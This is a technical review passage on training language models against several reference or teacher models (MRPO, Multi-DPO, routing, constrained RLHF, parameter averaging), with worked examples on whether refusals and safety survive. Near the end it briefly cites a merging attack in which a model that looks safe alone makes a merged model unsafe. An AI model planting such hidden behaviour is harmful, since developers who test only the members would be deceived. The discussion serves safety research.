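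Another remedy is Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, which applies DPO to fixed pairs but measures a reverse KL penalty on the policy's own responses. On a summarisation task, it ended closer to the reference than DPO and won more comparisons judged by GPT-4. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, still describe displacement as a critical issue for direct methods such as DPO. For pairs with similar likelihoods, they replace the DPO update with small random changes to the parameters, and move towards the changes that make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. An online version limits the policy's reverse KL from the reference, using the policy's own responses.

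Chen and colleagues stress that a limit on KL does not guarantee coverage. It also does not ensure that a very low risk stays low. If the mixture gives one harmful response in a million, a policy with a reverse KL of 1 from it can give them about 9.5% of the time.

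## What have experiments with several references found?

The two main experimental studies disagree, though their settings were very different. Le and colleagues found that preference training with two or three references beat ordinary DPO, while Wu and Echarghaoui found that DPO with almost any single reference beat mixtures of seven. Neither study tested whether the trained policy kept a particular property of a reference, such as how often it refuses harmful requests, so the evidence on which properties carry over is indirect.

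### Gains with two or three references

Le and colleagues used three chat models with about seven billion parameters each: Llama 2, a Mistral model and Qwen 1.5. In most tests, they started training from Llama or Mistral. MRPO used the other model as a second reference, while DPO used only the starting model as its reference. The table gives preference accuracy, the percentage of test pairs in which the policy's implied reward is higher for the preferred response. The first three datasets have only hundreds to a few thousand pairs.

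| Dataset | Llama, DPO | Llama, MRPO | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 93.9 | 97.2 | 98.7 | 99.5 |
| S2 | 94.4 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| S3 | 54.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 | 56.0 |
| HelpSteer | 68.9 | 73.6 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 69.8 | 72.9 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Nectar | 75.6 | 79.2 | 78.5 | 78.7 |

MRPO was ahead in all twelve comparisons. It gained more when training started from Llama. Le and colleagues attribute this to Mistral being the stronger model on these tasks. But they did not train Llama with Mistral as its only reference, so the gain might come from Mistral alone.

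Some of the differences are also uncertain. The paper treats two methods as statistically different if their averages are at least half a standard deviation apart. With five runs each, two equally good methods would be at least that far apart over 40% of the time. The largest gain, 6.5 points on S3, would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

A more serious problem is that the two methods' accuracies measure different things. The implied reward is β log(π(y)/ref(y)), and Le and colleagues used the mixed reference as ref for MRPO and the starting model for DPO. Suppose a policy's log-odds for the chosen response over the rejected one are −2, so it favours the rejected response. If the starting model's log-odds are −1 and the mixture's are −4, the same policy gets the pair wrong by DPO's measure and right by MRPO's. A higher accuracy therefore does not necessarily mean that the policy itself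 ranks responses better. The same problem applies to the larger reward margins that the paper reports for MRPO.

The helpfulness tests avoid this problem because they compare generated text. GPT-4o judged responses to 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. It preferred MRPO's response 45.0% of the time and DPO's 31.3%, with ties on the rest. On 300 prompts from AlpacaEval, the figures were 24.0% and 15.3%. If the two models were equally good, gaps this large would occur less than 1% of the time on HH-RLHF and about 2% of the time on AlpacaEval. GPT-4o judged only helpfulness, so the tests do not show whether MRPO made the model more or less harmless.

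### Did abilities pass from one model to another?

Le and colleagues also trained each of the three models on UltraFeedback with the other two as extra references, then tested them on six benchmarks. MRPO's average score was 1.0 to 1.3 points above DPO's. The paper does not use these results to study inheritance, but they allow a rough check of it because the scores of all the references are known. The table shows two of the benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

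| Benchmark | Starting model | Its score before training | Other references' scores | After DPO | After MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral | 49.6 | 23.9 and 21.1 | 53.7 | 60.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama | 23.9 | 49.6 and 21.1 | 22.0 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen | 21.1 | 49.6 and 23.9 | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Mistral | 44.5 | 37.8 and 53.6 | 53.3 | 51.4 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama | 37.8 | 44.5 and 53.6 | 39.5 | 45.3 |
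| TruthfulQA | Qwen | 53.6 | 44.5 and 37.8 | 54.8 | 54.9 |

The mathematics scores don't fit the idea that the policy inherits skills from its references. Mistral gained most from MRPO, although its two extra references scored less than half as high. Llama and Qwen had Mistral as a reference and stayed more than 25 points below it. For these two models, MRPO seems mainly to have prevented the small loss in mathematics that DPO caused. Llama's gain on TruthfulQA does fit the idea, since both of its extra references were better at that benchmark. But Qwen was also the best of Mistral's references on TruthfulQA, and Mistral did slightly worse with MRPO than with DPO.

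### What clipping does to inheritance

Part of the explanation may be that MRPO heavily alters the extra references. Le and colleagues report that models from different families can differ by hundreds of units in the log-probability of the same text, because their architecture, training data and tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) differ, so they clip the extra references' log-probabilities to a range around those of the first. The next table shows preference accuracy on S3, starting from Llama, for several maximum widths of this range. The second reference is another version of Llama in one column and Mistral in the other.

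| Maximum range | Second reference: Llama variant | Second reference: Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as DPO) | 54 | 54 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 56 | 61 |
| 1 | 53 | 49 |
| No clipping | 51 | 45 |

Without clipping, adding Mistral did more harm than good, and the training loss sometimes became infinite. With clipping at a maximum of 0.1, which most of the experiments used, Mistral helped more than the Llama variant did. Le and colleagues conclude that diverse references are better as long as one clips them.

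The two responses in a pair split the maximum clipping range in proportion to their log-probabilities summed over the references, so the less likely response gets the wider range. Suppose the first reference gives both responses −300, and the second gives −500 to the preferred response and −400 to the rejected one. The ranges are then 5.3% and 4.7%, and clipping changes the second reference's values to −316 and −314. Its log-odds for the preferred response shrink from −100 to −2.

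Clipping can reverse the second reference's ranking. For example, if the first reference gives the preferred and rejected responses log-probabilities of −300 and −320, the second gives them −500 and −480, and clipping keeps the second's values within 5% of the first's, then the second's values become −315 and −336. The second reference favoured the rejected response by 20 before clipping, but afterwards it favours the preferred one by 21 because the first reference does.

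Clipping also removes most of a safe second reference's power to exclude a harmful response. In the earlier example of one safe and one unsafe reference, the harmonic mixture without clipping gives the harmful answer 0.0003% of the time. If training starts from the unsafe model and the maximum range is 0.1, clipping raises the safe reference's probability for that answer from 0.0001% to 47%. The mixture then gives the answer 49% of the time, so adding the safe reference hardly helps. If training starts from the safe model, the mixture gives it less than 0.0002% of the time. On short responses like these, the mixture therefore keeps almost exactly the starting model's properties.

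The second reference can change the probability of a long response more than that of a short one. A range of 5% around a log-probability of −300 still allows it to make a response about three million times less likely. The limit also applies to increases, so an expert can't add much probability to a correct answer that the starting model rarely gives.

Clipping may also explain why the mixing weights made little difference. Le and colleagues' rule, which gives more weight to references that separate a pair sharply, matched or slightly beat the best of three fixed weights (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9). If the second reference gives both responses much less probability than the first does, the harmonic average is close to the second reference's probability divided by its mixing weight. That weight is the same for both responses, so it cancels from the log-odds.

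### Seven references and a smaller model

Wu and Echarghaoui trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. Their seven references were that model and six larger ones, with up to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Phi families. Each run used 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training.

They consider the original weighting rule unsound and propose four alternatives:

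- Weight each reference by how sharply it separates pairs in a separate validation set.
- Weight each reference by how often it ranks the validation pairs correctly.
- Weight each reference by how sharply it separated the pairs in the previous batch of training data.
- Use one reference per batch, chosen by Thompson sampling. This method keeps an estimate of how likely each reference is to improve validation accuracy, and usually picks one with a high estimate while still trying the others.

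The original rule uses the absolute difference between the two log-probabilities, which stays the same if the preference labels are swapped. One of their objections, that the rule depends on these labels and so leads to overfitting, is therefore mistaken. A better objection is that the weights change from pair to pair, so the same response can have different reference probabilities in different pairs. The loss then does not correspond to any single mixed policy, and the guarantees for mixtures do not strictly apply.

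On SafeRLHF, all four alternatives had higher average accuracy than the original rule. On UltraFeedback, the original rule and the previous-batch rule failed by the fifth batch, when the computation produced invalid numbers. Single-reference DPO, with any of six of the seven references, beat every multi-reference method on SafeRLHF and all but one on UltraFeedback. The exception was Multi-DPO with weights based on validation accuracy, and its lead was small enough to be due to chance.

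Weighting references by confidence can favour one that is often wrong, as happened with the seventh reference, Phi-3-Medium. It separated the two responses in each pair more sharply than any other reference but often ranked them in the wrong order. The rules based on sharpness gave it most of the weight and performed about as poorly as DPO with Phi-3 alone. Weighting by accuracy avoided this and kept the weights closer to equal. Thompson sampling had too little data. SafeRLHF provided only 100 batches, or about 14 for each reference, and validation accuracy often did not change after a batch.

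Wu and Echarghaoui also found that Multi-DPO did at least as well as MRPO in nearly every comparison, the opposite of what Le and colleagues report. They suggest that the reference is mainly a check on grammatical coherence and that the policy learns mostly from the preference pairs, in which case one reference is enough. They compare the reference's role to ridge regression, which pulls statistical estimates towards zero to keep them stable, even though nobody expects zero to be the right answer.

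They note that they used a small model, few runs and little data, did not fully tune β or the learning rate, and chose references of mostly similar quality. Larger differences between the references might change the result.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference may be how strongly the references could affect training. Wu and Echarghaoui divided each log-probability by the response's length but kept β at 0.1, the value that Le and colleagues used without this division. Suppose the log-odds between two 200-token responses are +20 under both the policy and reference 1, and −40 under reference 2. The table below shows the DPO margin m and the factor σ(−m), which scales the update.

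| Log-probabilities | Margin, reference 1 | Margin, reference 2 | Factor, reference 1 | Factor, reference 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| Divided by length | 0 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Without the division, changing the reference almost stops the update, though clipping would weaken this effect. The division makes the choice of reference hardly matter, which would explain why six very different references gave similar results and suggests that the finding may not hold for ordinary DPO. The division doesn't explain why mixtures did worse, because by the same calculation their updates should also be nearly the same. Perhaps some references, such as Phi-3, had much larger log-odds per token than this example assumes.

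Numerical errors are another possible cause. Wu and Echarghaoui blame the harmonic reference, which they describe as highly sensitive to tiny changes in its inputs. But if no reference's log-probability changes by more than a given amount, neither does the logarithm of the harmonic average. The references' log-probabilities were also fixed before training. The fault may therefore lie in the training code, which Wu and Echarghaoui wrote themselves because the standard library did not support several references.

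The two studies also treat clipping differently. Wu and Echarghaoui do not mention it, and their formula for MRPO does not include it. Le and colleagues found that without clipping, MRPO does worse than DPO when the references come from different families, and Multi-DPO does not converge. The two studies agree that mixing unaltered references from different families works badly.

Wu and Echarghaoui also measured accuracy differently. They counted a pair as correct if the policy gave the preferred response a higher average log-probability per token, regardless of the reference, so MRPO could not score higher just because the formula used another reference.

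Other work suggests that the choice of reference does matter. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues that this choice critically affects preference training and that researchers have neglected the question. A 2024 experiment also found a clear effect, even though its two candidate references differed only in their random seed.

### Averaging parameters or penalties

In that experiment, reported in *SALSA*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) built one reference from two models. They fine-tuned the same base model twice on the same data with different random seeds, then averaged the two models' parameters. The result, called a model soup, is a single network whose probabilities generally don't match those of any of the three mixtures. They started the policy from one of the two fine-tuned models and trained it by reinforcement learning with a reverse KL penalty towards the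 soup.

GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from models trained with the soup as the reference with answers from models trained as usual, with the starting model as the reference. Counting a tie as half a win, the soup versions won between 50.7% and 57.2% of comparisons, depending on the model and benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, they won about 54% for each of the three models tested. When Chegini and colleagues used only the second fine-tuned model as the reference, Mistral's win rate on Arena-Hard fell to 43%.

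The soup's advantage might not come from inherited properties. The best penalty strength was 0.01 with the soup and 0.2 with the ordinary reference, so the soup's policy could move away from its reference to increase reward with much less penalty. The ordinary method produced gibberish at 0.01. At high penalty strengths, the responses of the soup's policy shrank towards nothing, because an empty response incurred no KL penalty. Chegini and colleagues also found that the soup's responses scored higher on the reward model before any reinforcement learning, so the soup may simply have been a better reference.

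Chegini and colleagues also tried the average of two reverse KL penalties, one towards each fine-tuned model. This is the objective whose exact solution uses the geometric mixture. Its win rates against ordinary training were 48.4% and 47.2% on two benchmarks. They conclude that using several references this way is not effective and that averaging the parameters is crucial. But the method had 69 wins and 85 losses on one benchmark and 20 wins and 29 losses on the other, and each gap would arise by chance about one time in five. The test also shows little about combining models with different strengths, because the two references had learned from the same data and neither had a special ability or safety habit that the other lacked.

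Evidence on larger mixtures is scarce. Wu and Echarghaoui note that the paper that derived the exact geometric solution tested it with only two references. Le and colleagues tested at most three.

A second reference can help stabilise training as well as add new qualities. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* combines a pull towards the initial model, which limits reward hacking, with one towards the current policy, which keeps training stable. A second reference used only for stability does not need any ability that the first lacks.

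### Measuring whether a property survives

Wu and Echarghaoui trained on SafeRLHF but measured only how well the policy ranked pairs of responses, so they did not test whether safety carried over from the references. Testing this would require measuring how often each reference, the mixture and the trained policy give harmful responses to the same prompts. Accuracy on pairs cannot replace this measurement, because it leaves out responses that appear in no pair.

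*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) includes part of such a test. Its method fine-tunes a model on an ordinary task with some harmful examples added, while a KL penalty holds certain safety-related tokens near a mixed reference distribution. The evaluation measures task accuracy and how often harmful prompts succeed, as judged by a separate safety model. These results can show whether safety survives fine-tuning and how much ability is lost in preserving it, but not which reference model the safety came from.

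Distillation research has gone further in tracing abilities to their sources. *No Pain, More Gain* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of each teacher's ability a student recovered in five domains. The teachers came from the same original model but had different later training. The student struggled to recover some of their abilities, and its initial benchmark scores did not reliably predict how well it would do. It recovered more on average when it started from an equal merge of the teachers' parameters, adjusted to include more of the teachers whose abilities lagged, than when it started from the equal merge alone.

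Such losses could also have causes other than averaging. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) contrasts averaging with sending each prompt only to the teacher for its domain, which avoids diluting that teacher's probabilities. But all the teachers still train the same student, so training in one domain can interfere with what the student learned in another.

Approximations can also remove properties that an exact mixture would keep. *SMOPD* (2026) trains a student with forward KL towards an arithmetic mixture of its teachers' next-token probabilities. To save computation, it includes only tokens that are among the most likely for at least one teacher. A token with a small probability under every teacher therefore has zero probability in the target, whereas an exact arithmetic mixture would keep it. An experiment on inheritance would need to measure the mixture that the code computes, as well as the references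 and the trained model.

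## What can be done when averaging would destroy the property?

Before training, a developer can test whether a mixture has lost a property by sampling responses from it. If it has, the developer can instead give each prompt a single reference, block updates that conflict with other references, rank the aims, or limit a measured score such as the rate of harmful responses. Another option is to average the models' parameters instead of their probabilities. Most tests of these methods used mathematics, coding or medical questions, so there is less evidence about safety.

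### Checking the mixture before training

A first check is to estimate the agreement F. The earlier estimate for two references extends to any number of them. The developer draws responses from one reference and scores them with the others:

F = average, over responses y from ref₁, of (ref₂(y)/ref₁(y))^w₂ · … · (ref_K(y)/ref₁(y))^w_K

Multiplying each term by ref₁(y) gives g(y), the geometric average before rescaling, because the mixing weights sum to 1.

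This estimate is noisy for long responses, because the ratios span many orders of magnitude and a few rare responses with huge ratios dominate the average. With two equally weighted references, the variance of a single term is 1 − F². Reducing the error to about 10% of F therefore takes 100 · (1/F² − 1) samples, which is 300 if F is 0.5 and about a million if F is 0.01.

F can easily be that low. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured a KL divergence of about 0.04 per token between a student and a specialist trained from the same model, and about 0.19 between the student and a larger outside model. Over 300 tokens, these add up to 12 and 57. If the log-ratios roughly followed a normal distribution, F with equal weights would be about 0.05 for the specialist and less than one millionth for the outside model.

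A better method is to pick a reference at random for each response, with the mixing weights as probabilities, and sample the response from it. The responses then come from the arithmetic mixture M, and the average of g(y)/M(y) is again F. These ratios never exceed 1, so no single response can dominate the average. If F is 0.01, 9,900 samples are enough to match the precision that took a million before.

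The developer can also use these ratios to sample from the geometric mixture, by keeping each response with probability g(y)/M(y). The kept responses follow the geometric mixture exactly, and the share kept estimates F. In the earlier example of two safe references that refuse in different words, 10,000 draws would contain about 9,801 refusals and 199 harmful answers. The developer would keep all the harmful answers but only about 2% of the refusals, leaving about 198 refusals and 199 harmful answers. Replacing g with h gives samples from the harmonic mixture.

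The developer can then test the kept responses for the property itself. If none of 300 kept responses is harmful, the mixture's risk is probably below 1%. Ruling out a risk above one in a million would take about three million kept responses, none of them harmful. When F is tiny, the procedure discards almost every response, and the developer has to approximate the mixture, as Chan and colleagues did.

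The next table matches four remedies with the losses they are meant to prevent.

| What would be lost | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal that references word differently, or an ability or style that only one has | Routing each prompt to one reference | Little protection outside each reference's domain |
| Skill in one domain, through training in another | Guarding by the other references | Every reference scores every response |
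| An important aim, in exchange for a lesser one | A priority order | The last aims get little training |
| Safety, when the reward favours harmful responses | An explicit limit on harm | Needs a reliable measure of harm |

Parameter averaging is not in the table because it guarantees none of these things.

### Routing each prompt to one reference

Routing is now common in distillation. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student writes a response, and a specialist teacher chosen by the prompt's domain scores that response. Training then raises the probability of tokens to which the specialist assigns a higher probability than the student does, and lowers the probability of the others. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models whose developers used this method, usually with domain labels to choose the teacher.

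Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a system with seven specialists, covering tool use, professional work, software engineering, long documents, mathematics, code and science, and chat. The chat specialist also covers safety. During distillation, the student learns only from the specialists' scores, with no reward for solving tasks and no penalty for moving away from a reference.

Each prompt has only one teacher, so no averaging takes place. If training reached its ideal end point, the student would have every property that the chosen teacher has on that prompt, including a consistent style or a rare ability. Properties measured as averages over many prompts may not carry over, as is the case whenever mixing weights vary from prompt to prompt. The same rule could work in DPO, because all pairs still refer to one well-defined policy if the choice of reference depends only on the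 prompt.

Ma and colleagues compared routing with other ways of combining three specialist models, one each for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The table shows how much of the specialists' improvement over the starting model each method kept, averaged over the three domains.

| Method | Improvement kept |
|---|---|
| Routing, with the student writing the responses | 94% |
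| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 88% |
| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 86% |
| Imitating responses written by the specialists | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 33% |

Even when each prompt goes to one specialist, as in the imitation method, how the student learns matters. In *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) first had a student imitate the pooled responses of four specialists. On a telecoms customer-service task, the larger of their two specialists had a 76% chance of succeeding four times out of four, but the student had only a 66% chance. They suspect that the student had too little capacity for so many behaviours and averaged across them. A second phase, in which the specialists scored the student's own responses, raised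 its chance to 75%.

Ma and colleagues trained their specialists from the same model as the student, which turned out to matter. When they replaced the mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger outside model, the student's score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, fell from 65.3% to 51.6%, below its starting score of 54.5%. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible way around this, Δ-MOPD, which transfers only the changes that specialist training made to a teacher's predictions.

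### What routing leaves unprotected

Routing protects little outside the specialists' domains. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained students with several mathematics specialists and tested them on competition problems. The students improved on the easier benchmarks but averaged 11.2 points below their starting model on the harder ones.

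Some of this loss arose because the specialists had themselves got worse at the harder problems. Wang and colleagues' sorting of the benchmarks also contributed, because they counted a benchmark as outside the training domain if at least one specialist scored at most 97% of the starting model's score on it. But a student taught by a single larger model, which was generally better than the starting model, still scored 3.0 points below the starting model on the harder benchmarks.

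Skills can also fail to combine. A student that learned coding from one teacher and work with long documents from another improved at both, but was no better than its starting model at coding tasks that involved long documents. Wang and colleagues eliminated the losses outside the training domain by combining a stronger teacher with broader data. They also tried replay, in which part of the training keeps the student close to the starting model's behaviour. Compared with plain distillation, replay raised scores on five of eight benchmarks outside the training domain and slightly lowered scores within it.

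A teacher also influences the student outside its own domain, because all the teachers change the same parameters. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* with one teacher strong in mathematics and another strong in science and instruction following. When the mathematics teacher scored a larger share of the prompts, the student's results in science, coding and instruction following fell towards that teacher's lower level. When the teachers swapped domains, the same three results rose as the science teacher's share grew, even though that teacher was now teaching mathematics.

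In another experiment, giving the mathematics specialist more prompts made the student worse at mathematics. The science specialist was also good at mathematics and, unlike the mathematics specialist, came from the same original model as the student. Li and colleagues found that teachers sharing the student's original model have a much stronger influence on the student.

They warn that routing "should not be treated as a strict capability or safety boundary". If the chat teacher handles safety, as in Motif 3, a request for malicious code might go to a coding teacher that never learned to refuse it. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that even distillation on harmless tasks made students more likely to comply with harmful requests. A developer who relies on routing therefore needs harmful prompts from every domain and a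 safe teacher to score the responses.

In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a student model with 1.7 billion parameters became safer when a safe teacher scored the student's responses than when the student learned from the teacher's responses. The safety prompts also need a large enough share of the training. *Open-MOPD* points out that a domain's share depends on its number of tokens, not its number of prompts. If half of the prompts are harmful requests with 50-token refusals and the other half are mathematics problems with 5,000-token solutions, the refusals make up about 1% of the tokens.

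### Guarding by the other teachers

One way to limit interference between domains is to let the other teachers score the same response. In Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, the routed teacher still sets the target, but the other teachers affect training in two ways:

1. For each token, the method checks whether the routed teacher and another teacher both find it more likely than a fixed reference model does, or both less likely. If so, the routed teacher's signal becomes stronger. If they disagree, it becomes weaker.
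2. The method computes the parameter change that each teacher's scores call for. Where the two changes point in conflicting directions, it removes some or all of the conflicting part of the routed teacher's change. A lower limit on the size of what remains keeps the student learning from the routed teacher.

The next table gives average scores for a four-billion-parameter student with two teachers, one for mathematics and one for medicine. In the second row, a separate student learned from each teacher.

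| Training | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 41.0 |
| One teacher only | 44.3 | 47.9 |
| Both teachers, with routing | 46.0 | 39.5 |
| Both teachers, with routing and guarding | 47.6 | 48.2 |

With plain routing, the student ended up worse at medicine than before training. Guarding recovered the loss and slightly improved mathematics. Across four combinations of domains and student sizes, it raised medical scores by 5.6 to 8.8 points over plain routing. Mathematics and coding combined well even without guarding. The medical teacher came from a different model than the student, while the other two teachers came from the four-billion-parameter student's own model, so closely related teachers may again have had more influence.

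Tian and colleagues note that training requires more compute because of the extra scoring and gradient computation. The protection also covers only the effect of one small update on the current response, so it doesn't guarantee that the student will still do well in the other domain after many updates.

A simpler method compares the student with all the teachers on each token. In *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (Lin, Long and colleagues, 2026), training raises a token's probability if every teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and lowers it if every teacher assigns it a lower one. If the teachers disagree, the student follows the routed teacher, unless another teacher's probability differs from the student's in the opposite direction by a factor of more than 2.2. Training then skips the update for that token.

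With a mathematics teacher and a coding teacher, this raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 27.9% under plain routing to 32.9%. Mathematics scores rose by about one point on average. The strictest version, which skipped a token at any disagreement, eventually skipped more than 90% of tokens and did no better than plain routing.

Skipping an update resembles abstaining in consensus sampling, since it leaves the student unchanged. If a coding teacher favours a harmful token and a safety teacher considers it 100 times less likely than the student does, the student does not learn it. However, the student also keeps any harmful habits that the teachers disagree about. Neither study tested safety.

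### Ranking the aims

Routing by domain does not help when several aims, such as being correct and being brief, apply to the same prompt. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) ranks the aims instead. In a lexicographic ranking, a lower aim counts only when the higher ones do not decide, just as later letters affect the order of words in a dictionary only when the earlier letters match.

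The method scores each response on the aims in ranked order, and the specialist for the first aim on which the response falls short becomes the teacher for that response. A response falls short on an aim such as correctness if it doesn't get full marks, and on an aim with a continuous scale if it scores below the average of other responses to the same prompt. A response that passes every check doesn't change the student. A second step removes any part of the chosen specialist's correction that opposes a higher-ranked specialist.

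Some averaging remains. Before the second step, the training target for each token is a geometric mixture of the student's and the specialist's predictions, with a weight of 0.9 on the specialist. But this mixture only softens each step towards one specialist and does not include the other specialists' predictions.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on competition mathematics. The table shows how much of the best specialist's improvement each method kept.

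| Method | Correct answers | Quality of reasoning | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialists, ranked aims | 103% | 103% | 47% |
| Two specialists, equal parameter average | 61% | 62% | 67% |
| Four specialists, ranked aims | 91% | 89% | 28% |
| Four specialists, equal parameter average | 31% | 52% | 40% |

For four specialists, the second column measures only the correctness of the reasoning. The percentages for correct answers are uncertain by about 15 points because the specialists had raised accuracy by only three or four percentage points. Still, the ranking worked as designed. When Jang and colleagues instead chose among the four specialists at random, accuracy fell below that of the starting model. With ranking, the student kept 54% of the improvement in accuracy without the second step and 91% with it.

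The drawback is that the last aims get little training. If half of the responses pass each check, only one in 16 reaches the fifth aim. With four specialists, two of the lower aims, checking one's work and avoiding unnecessary steps, ended up slightly worse than in the starting model. A developer could rank safety first, but would need a score that detects unsafe responses. If nearly every response failed that check, almost no responses would be left for training the other aims. Jang and colleagues call their method a local heuristic. It makes the top aim likely to be preserved but doesn't guarantee a minimum level for it.

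### Setting an explicit limit on harm

A developer can set such a limit directly. The policy then has one reference, chosen for fluency and ability, and safety becomes a separate condition:

maximise (expected reward of π) − β · KL(π || ref), subject to (expected harm score of π) ≤ d

Researchers call this constrained or safe RLHF. The harm score c(y) could be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, so that d is the highest acceptable rate of harmful responses. The standard way to solve such a problem is to subtract λ · c(y) from the reward, where λ is zero if the policy already meets the limit and otherwise just large enough to meet it. The best policy is then

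π(y) = ref(y) · exp((r(y) − λ · c(y))/β) / Z

During training, one can measure the average harm score of the policy's own responses, raise λ when that average is above the limit, and lower λ when it is below.

Suppose 1% of the reference's responses are harmful, β is 0.1, and the reward model scores harmful responses 0.5 higher than the rest. Without a limit, training raises the rate of harmful responses to 60%. Limiting the rate to 0.1% requires a λ of about 0.73. The limit doesn't change the relative odds of harmless responses, so a correct proof does not become less likely just because a cautious model would rarely write it. The limit also applies to the trained policy, not just to its reference.

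The weak point of this limit is that, unlike the arithmetic mixture's guarantee, it works only if someone or something can recognise harmful responses. Suppose the harm score in the example misses one harmful response in 20. Training pushes the measured rate down to 0.1%, but the missed responses keep their extra reward, and the true rate is about 7%. A limit on the average over all prompts can also hide harm concentrated on a few of them. An average of 0.1% allows a rate of 10% on one prompt in a hundred.

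An adjustable λ has an advantage over a fixed weighted sum of rewards, which requires the developer to guess the right trade-off beforehand. When Jang and colleagues tried such a sum as a comparison, with equal weights for correctness, quality of reasoning and brevity, the average response shrank from 16,300 to 6,200 tokens and accuracy fell from 71% to 56%. Giving correctness 25 times the weight of each of the other aims brought accuracy back to 70%. Another comparison rewarded quality and brevity only in correct answers. It kept 70% of the specialists' improvement in accuracy without a special weight, although this rule doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy either.

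### Averaging parameters

Averaging the parameters of several models, as Chegini and colleagues did for their reference, gives a single network that takes no more compute to run than one of them. The averaged network does not output a mixture of the models' probabilities, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its parameters.

Averaging the parameters of two models can lose a property even when their policies are identical. For example, suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and the log-odds that it refuses a request are a · b. One model has a = 3 and b = 1, and another has a = −3 and b = −1. Both have log-odds of 3, so they refuse 95% of the time, and so does every mixture of their probabilities. But averaging their parameters gives a = 0 and b = 0, which produces a model that refuses only half of the time.

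This is less likely if the models come from the same starting model and have changed little since. For small changes in its parameters, a network's output is nearly linear in them, so averaging the parameters nearly averages the scores the network gives each token before converting them into probabilities. Averaging those scores gives exactly the token-by-token geometric mixture, so an average of closely related models should have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as that mixture.

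Averaging also dilutes what each specialist has learned. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, the average of three specialists kept 33% of their improvement, about what one would expect if each specialist's changes counted for a third. Task arithmetic, which adds up the changes instead, kept 86%, though the share ranged from 73% in mathematics to 100% in instruction following.

Studies of safety in merged models have had mixed results. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five specialist models in all ten pairs, and the merged models still complied with almost none of the direct harmful requests in AdvBench. The five original models had safety training, so this is evidence that merging can preserve safety when every model has it, at least for simple requests.

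Safety weakens when one of the averaged models lacks it. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged instruction-tuned models with their base models in varying proportions. As the base models' share grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, fell towards the base models' level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model. These results are consistent with that, but the two-parameter example shows that an averaged model's behaviour need not lie between that of its members.

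*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that merged models may show unsafe behaviour that none of their members had. It mentions SafeMERGE, which merges only selected layers to preserve safety. The danger is greater if a member comes from an untrusted source, since *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can prepare a model that seems safe alone but makes the merged model unsafe. Testing the members for safety is therefore not enough. The merged model is easier to test than a geometric mixture of whole responses, because a developer can sample from it directly.
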